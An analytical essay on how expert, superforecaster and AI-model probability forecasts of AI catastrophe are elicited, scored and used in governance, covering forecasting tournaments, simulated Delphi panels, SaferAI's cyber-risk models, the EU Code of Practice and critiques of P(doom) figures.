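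Although participants could earn money for persuading others, neither side changed the other's views much in four months of argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their view, and do so more freely when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. It notes that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

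The overestimate fits their explanation well. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts is weaker evidence for it, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable than it was in 2022 should also make ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones.

Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. They had debated in written threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details, and a second had wanted to set up calls. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so a change in the experts' median could partly reflect who remained. The Unjournal, which commissions independent evaluations of research, had reviewers assess the working paper. It later used the AI model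 Claude to compare the journal version with their suggestions. According to that comparison, several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical inference, had not been adopted.

Big shifts among the sceptics were also unlikely for a mathematical reason. A rational person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A superforecaster who puts the probability of extinction at 0.38% can therefore see at most a 13% chance of being persuaded to adopt the experts' 3%, since 0.13 × 3% is about 0.38%. So it isn't very surprising that most of them stayed where they were. The same argument is a much weaker excuse for the experts, who could consistently have thought a large drop in their estimates likely, as long as they saw a small chance of an even larger rise.

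In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all of them domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. This time the participants worked together to find cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

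Good cruxes are hard to find when estimates are that far apart. If a sceptic at 0.12% thinks some event has a 10% chance of happening by 2030, seeing it happen can raise her estimate to 1.2% at most. Only an event she gives a 0.6% chance or less could raise it to 20%. The two sides could agree on what would count as a warning sign and still expect to disagree in 2030, because the sceptics don't expect to see one.

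### The first resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Language models also scored higher than most participants expected on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY).

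| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For an event that happens, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% scores 0.84, while 50% would have scored 0.25 (lower is better). The experts did better, but both groups did badly. The same improvement in language models drove all four results, so they should count as closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

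On climate technology, both groups instead expected more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

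Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over a typical individual. Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and another that continued the current trend. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. The Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that didn't happen. A trend line does well under those conditions. It would also have correctly predicted no AI catastrophe in every year so far, and would keep predicting none until one occurred.

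Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any long-run risk, so the check did not show readers which side to believe about 2100, though many had hoped it would. This doesn't establish that forecasting skill is irrelevant to existential risk. Thirty-eight questions are a crude measure of skill, and the participants were fairly similar in ability, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest relationship. More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists; superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

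### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP, the Institute's later panel, has also already been tested. In August and September 2025, it asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions chosen in 2000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports median forecasts for 2030 of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

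On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

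In ordinary terms the event has happened, four years early, but the forecast hasn't resolved because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution. It requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A proof published in 2027 could qualify by the end of 2030. But the only earlier award, for the Poincaré conjecture, came seven years after publication, and a similar delay would make the official answer "no". Some panelists may have said 20% because they doubted the AI's ability, and others because they had read the rules. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the Institute interviewed, had read them and gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030.

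A single event shows very little about calibration. A "yes" would favour Mayland's 40% over the panel's 20% by two to one, which is about as much evidence as one toss landing heads gives that a coin has heads on both sides.

The panel's other misses are more worrying because they all underestimated AI progress. LEAP's median expert expected AI to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed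 $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of Millennium calibre was about 2054.

LEAP's experts gave much higher probabilities of catastrophe when told to assume rapid progress, so if they underestimate the speed of progress, their overall risk estimates are probably too low by their own reasoning. But Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or GDP by now. Catastrophe is also an effect on the world, and a panel that predicts test scores poorly may be better at predicting how slowly such effects follow.

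### Language models as forecasters

Since September 2026, the Institute has also collected forecasts from AI models. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median forecast of four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The Institute repeats the exercise every week, which would be hard to sustain with a human panel.

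In the first published run, the median of four models' forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. LEAP's experts had given 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 on a similar question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a range for 2050 from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, the other two forecasts must both be at least 4.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier.

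Three models that roughly agree do not provide three independent estimates, because they were trained on much of the same text and can all retrieve the human forecasts that AIRO is supposed to supplement.

The main argument for trusting superforecasters is their record on ordinary questions. The Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its July 2026 announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the humans. The Institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed sample of people who worked largely alone. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters and has an interest in the result, but the Institute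 also lists the age of the baseline as a caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

A contest with live opponents had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. In mid-2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. The best systems are therefore probably about as good as skilled humans on questions of this kind.

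Some of that skill may not transfer to AI risk questions. On many ForecastBench questions, the forecaster sees the current price on a prediction market. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price, after adjusting for the number of attempts. A system can therefore rank near the top by staying close to the crowd's estimate. This may help less in forecasting an AI catastrophe in 2050, because the available crowd disagrees so much that people began looking for a better method.

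AI progress may also be an unusually hard subject for the models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance to AI solving a Millennium Problem that year. He also reports that when the Institute tested models on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. AIRO also relies on conditional forecasts. When each model assumed faster progress over the next six months, its probability of catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, but there is no track record yet for judging whether that number is reliable.

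Forecasts of rare events would be hard to score even if they all resolved next month. Suppose a model gives 1% to each of 100 independent disasters whose true probability is 0.1%. There is a 90% chance that none of them happens and the model's forecasts look fine. If 1% were correct, there would still be a 37% chance that none happened. A hundred resolved questions would therefore give only weak evidence of a tenfold overestimate, and AIRO's headline question will resolve only once. Parity on short-run questions makes it reasonable to consider the models' forecasts for 2050, as we do superforecasters', but it doesn't show whether 6% is closer to the truth than 2%.

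In *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026), Lorenz and Fritz try to test language models without waiting for outcomes. They give one model five expert roles, such as malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst, and run Delphi rounds among them, with another instance of the model summarising the arguments. Nobody can observe the true risk, so they check whether the panel's estimates are accurate on similar quantities that are known and whether they improve when the panel gets more evidence, as any reliable estimates should.

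In the first test, the panel estimated an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, given the other agents' scores. The two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other agents' scores was off by 12 to 20. Correlations between the estimates and the true scores were between 0.91 and 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. The panel was clearly using its knowledge of the agents, as it should, but estimating a known agent's score on an existing test is much easier than answering a question about an unprecedented attack.

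Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, where experts estimated how much an AI model would help someone develop malware, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. In another, on ransomware, the models' estimates of a typical ransom were far too low. According to their written reasoning, most had multiplied the amount paid by the 30% chance that a victim pays at all, although the question asked only about victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, which with human experts would have required reconvening the panel, and most of the gap disappeared.

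The simulated panels are much less diverse than they look. In the ransomware study, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after discussion. The same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after discussion. Five personas played by one model are therefore closer to one expert asked five times than to a panel of five, and their agreement after the final round is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is.

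The third study, on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, had the longest horizons. For 2050 under strong warming, both models estimated about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

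## Using elicited probabilities in AI governance

Some government decisions depend much less than others on accurate probabilities. An official choosing which of 24 risks to investigate first needs only their order, which stays the same if a panel overestimates every risk by a factor of two. An official checking one risk against a legal limit needs its actual probability, because the same error could make a risk below the limit appear to exceed it.

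### Ranking risks and comparing policies

Saeri and colleagues designed their Delphi study mainly for ranking. The panel's top five risks were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information, which all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5. Those scores are so close that a government should treat the five as tied. The order also depends on the measure. False information nearly matches dangerous capabilities on average severity, but the panel gave it a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. An agency responsible for preventing mass casualties would care more about the chance of catastrophe.

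The panel also rated who should act. On nearly every risk, the experts gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. These ratings are partly moral judgements, so later events cannot show whether they were accurate.

To decide where to spend money, a government needs to know how much each policy would change the risk. A ranking of risks isn't enough, because the largest risk may also be the hardest to reduce. Under the Delphi's mitigation scenario, estimates fell most for risks that had started high. Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether the experts thought those risks were easier to reduce or the estimates just had further to fall.

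Conditional forecasts can make a helpful policy look harmful. LEAP's panel gave probabilities of catastrophe for slow and rapid AI progress, and an organiser could ask the same question with and without a licensing law. Suppose forecasters see a 20% chance of a frightening AI incident in the next few years. Without the law, they put the risk of catastrophe at 10% after such an incident and 2% otherwise. They believe the law would cut the risk by a fifth in either case, but that it has an 80% chance of passing after an incident and only a 10% chance otherwise. Their conditional forecasts are then 5.9% if the law passes and 2.4% if it doesn't. A minister might conclude that the law more than doubles the risk, although every forecaster thinks it reduces it.

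The organiser can avoid this by asking what would happen if a coin toss decided whether the law passed. The result of a coin toss isn't evidence about incidents, so the same forecasters would answer 2.9% with the law and 3.6% without it. If they all overestimate the danger tenfold, the law still cuts the risk by a fifth, but it saves only a tenth as many lives as they think, which matters when the law is expensive.

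### Modelling the risk of cyberattacks

A risk model replaces one large question with many smaller ones. In December 2025, researchers led by the non-profit SaferAI published one of the first attempts to do this for AI-assisted cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it.

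The team first defined nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The scenarios ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The team favoured attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to help with.

It then split each scenario into frequency, probability and harm. Frequency is the number of attackers times the number of attempts each makes in a year. Probability is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The team broke each attempt down into steps, such as getting into the network and moving between machines. An attempt fails if any step fails, so the model multiplies together each step's chance of success, given that the previous step worked. Harm is the damage in dollars from a successful attack.

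For each factor, the team first used incident data and reports on known criminal groups to estimate a baseline, assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. To check that its reviewers were paying attention, the team sent one of them twelve probabilities with the reasons for each. It had falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons, and the reviewer objected to all three.

Next, the team linked the factors to scores on two hacking benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor, the experts considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated the factor's value if criminals had an AI model that could solve everything up to that task and little beyond it. An analyst can then test a new AI model on the benchmark and look up the risk without reconvening the panel.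 However, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimates for phishing are based on scores for technical tasks.

The experts gave their values under the IDEA protocol. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, has ten factors with five capability levels each, so each expert had 50 values to estimate. Because experts answer four questions about each value, a full round requires 200 numbers as well as written reasons. To reduce the work, the team skipped factors whose baseline probability was at least 85%. One model could still take up to a month of part-time work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine agreed to take part.

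Finally, a computer combined the answers by repeatedly picking an expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's stated range, and multiplying the values together. This produced a distribution of possible annual losses.

In a hypothetical case, criminals make 100 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $10 million, so the expected annual loss is 100 × 0.02 × $10 million = $20 million. If AI raises the success rate to 4%, the expected loss rises to $40 million. A safeguard that lowered the rate to 3% would reduce the expected loss by $10 million a year, and an official can compare that saving with the safeguard's cost.

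Errors multiply in the same way. If the real figures are 200 attempts, an 8% success rate and $20 million per attack, the loss is $320 million, eight times the estimate. Small errors in the steps of an attack also compound. If an attack has five steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 50% to 60% raises the attack's chance of success from 3.1% to 7.8%. Some errors will cancel if the experts are too high on one factor and too low on another, but a panel that underestimates AI in general will tend to be too low on all of them.

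The relative increase is more reliable than the total. If the experts are wrong about the cost of an attack, but AI doesn't change that cost, their estimate that AI doubles the loss is unaffected. More criminals will probably try an attack once it succeeds more often, and the SaferAI team's models leave out this effect, which would make the increase larger. If the number of attempts in the example also rose to 150, the loss would triple.

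Of the nine scenarios, only the one about ransomware attacks on small businesses had a human panel. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts for all nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, so a regulator who looked only at the probabilities would have thought that the two panels agreed. But the simulated experts' quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

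In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled expected loss was higher with the best AI systems of autumn 2025 than at baseline. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, it was lower. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but the team attributes part of the drop to the shape of the distributions they gave. Suppose nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $100 million, for an average of $10.9 million. An estimator who expects AI to double the typical cost, and gives a narrow range around $2 million, leaves out the rare $100 million attack and so lowers the average by more than 80%.

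The SaferAI team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, but its models are already useful for identifying which steps AI helps with most. Some of their predictions can also be checked against what happens. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual losses stay flat, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

### Testing a risk against a limit

Some researchers want a numerical risk limit for AI like the one in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can estimate such rates from component tests and the record of a very large number of flights.

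Saeri and colleagues write that many frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". They also call 10% a "descriptive reference level", not an objective threshold, and describe their figures as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. These caveats are compatible with the first claim because a 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, and a government would presumably set its limit for a million deaths far lower. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, the panel's estimate would have to be about 200 times too high for the true risk to be acceptable.

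So the verdict can hold even if the estimate is far off, but it may depend on how catastrophe is defined. The panel's definition includes $100 billion in losses, and a government might tolerate a 2% annual chance of that. The 10% level would also sort the 24 risks poorly, because the 95% interval for false information, 8.9% to 18.1%, includes it.

The European Union has set no such number for AI. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art, but they can give the estimate in words. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" and a combination of "unlikely" with "high" impact, and it doesn't define how likely "unlikely" is. It lists expert panels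 as an optional method for gathering background information, alongside web searches and literature reviews, so a company could comply without asking any expert for a probability.

The limits mostly concern what a model can do. For the main risks, companies must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and may add risk estimates to them. They can release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as inaccuracy in similar past assessments. The SaferAI team objects that capability tiers don't measure the risk itself, so nobody can say how much a safeguard has reduced it. The team's alternative, a limit on expected harm, is still only a proposal.

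The Code does require companies to make one kind of forecast, an estimate of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts. This is a good use for elicitation because a company will often learn within a year or two whether its estimate was right.

International assessments have been more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the probability of losing control of AI "particularly contested" and gives no probability in its advice on responding to that uncertainty. It instead describes a dilemma in which early preparation costs money and may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave too little time. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise existing research every year.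 Under that remit, the panel can cite other people's elicitations but doesn't have to run its own.

Either body could borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives ordinary words fixed meanings. IPCC reports use "likely" only for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. They also grade confidence in each finding from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how much experts agree. "Low confidence" would be a useful label for most AI risk estimates. The likelihood scale is less suitable because its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1%. That term would apply to both the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction and a probability of one in a million, though the two would justify very different policies.

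### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of AI existential risk. There are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, and they think theory can't supply one. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves personal judgement, and the middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave probabilities of extinction ranging from 0.25% to 12%.

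Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other questions can't show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better forecaster needs about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of getting a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion to have the same chance of getting a better Brier score.

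Those numbers are so large because few of the imagined events are rare. A test of several hundred rare events could show that a forecaster overestimates rare events like those in the test, but it would not show whether a panel is right about AI.

The logarithmic score does not reward forecasters for inflating their estimates. Some critics think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range, because the score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens. But a forecaster torn equally between 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also what she should believe.

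Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is harder to answer. They argue that a government that restricts the open release of AI models disadvantages people who would have benefited, and owes them a justification that doesn't depend on a belief they could reasonably reject. An expert panel's 3% estimate of the risk doesn't meet that standard. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as research and think it may help private companies, and their argument is aimed at existential risk. It counts heavily against a policy threshold based on the probability of extinction, but much less against a model of ransomware risk, which can draw on data about past attacks, victims and prices.

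Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies that policy already depends on guesses about the future. A government that speeds up a technology is guessing at its harms and benefits just as much as one that regulates it. She thinks the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. This is right, and it means inaction also needs a justification. It doesn't make the survey's 5% accurate, and Grace doesn't claim that it does. She recommends treating such figures as rough estimates, and often as a reason for urgent further analysis rather than for acting on the exact number.

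Some policies make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. Requiring companies to report serious incidents is probably worthwhile whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. A long pause in AI development, however, might be reckless if the chance is 0.1% and overdue if it is 10%. The most drastic policies therefore depend most on the estimates that are least reliable.

Another reply, from Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, is that stated numbers give people who disagree a common reference. The SaferAI team hopes its models will have the same benefit, since two experts using them can find that they disagree only about the number of attackers. A single probability of extinction is less helpful, because two people who answer 3% and 0.38% can see how far apart they are but not why.

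In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities but stop relying on them alone. He gives the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Whether a roll will show a star is uncertain both because the roll is random and because three sides are hidden. Only one side in six definitely has a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides might also have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who has to name a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

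For AI, Lohn would have experts divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is 100% minus N, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N). An expert with 25% for C and 75% for N gives a probability of 25% and a Plausibility of 25%. Another, with 0.1% for C, 0.3% for N and 99.6% for ignorance, also gives a probability of 25%, but a Plausibility of 99.7%. A minister should want to know which expert gave the estimate, since more research could easily change the second one's mind.

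Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. The analyst's assumptions can therefore change the Belief about tenfold. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

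Lohn's method also leaves part of the decision open. Suppose an expert assigns 6% to C, 24% to N and 70% to ignorance, and the possible loss is $1 billion. If Belief and Plausibility set the lower and upper limits, the expected loss is between $60 million and $760 million. A $50 million safeguard that removed the danger would be worth buying anywhere in that range. For a $500 million safeguard, the official has to decide how cautious to be, which is a political choice that a single probability would have hidden. Plausibility alone is a poor guide, because it will be high for almost any unprecedented disaster that nobody can rule out. Even so, it would take little effort for policymakers to do what Lohn wants, which is to also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

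Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that people who exchange these numbers are always trying to make decisions. Forecasts also serve as small talk, attract attention and build reputations. He sees some value in AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters, which can be checked and might help us understand larger ones. But he thinks even an accurate forecast can fail to help. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power without seriously considering whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

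The objection is strong against a bare probability of doom, which doesn't describe what would happen. It is weaker against the cyber models, because each one specifies an attacker, a target and a method. However, the SaferAI team chose its scenarios largely from attacks that were already common, and acknowledges that AI might produce new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI worm. The team considered this acceptable because the models covered only the next twelve months. That period has ended, so anyone reusing the models should first choose the scenarios again.
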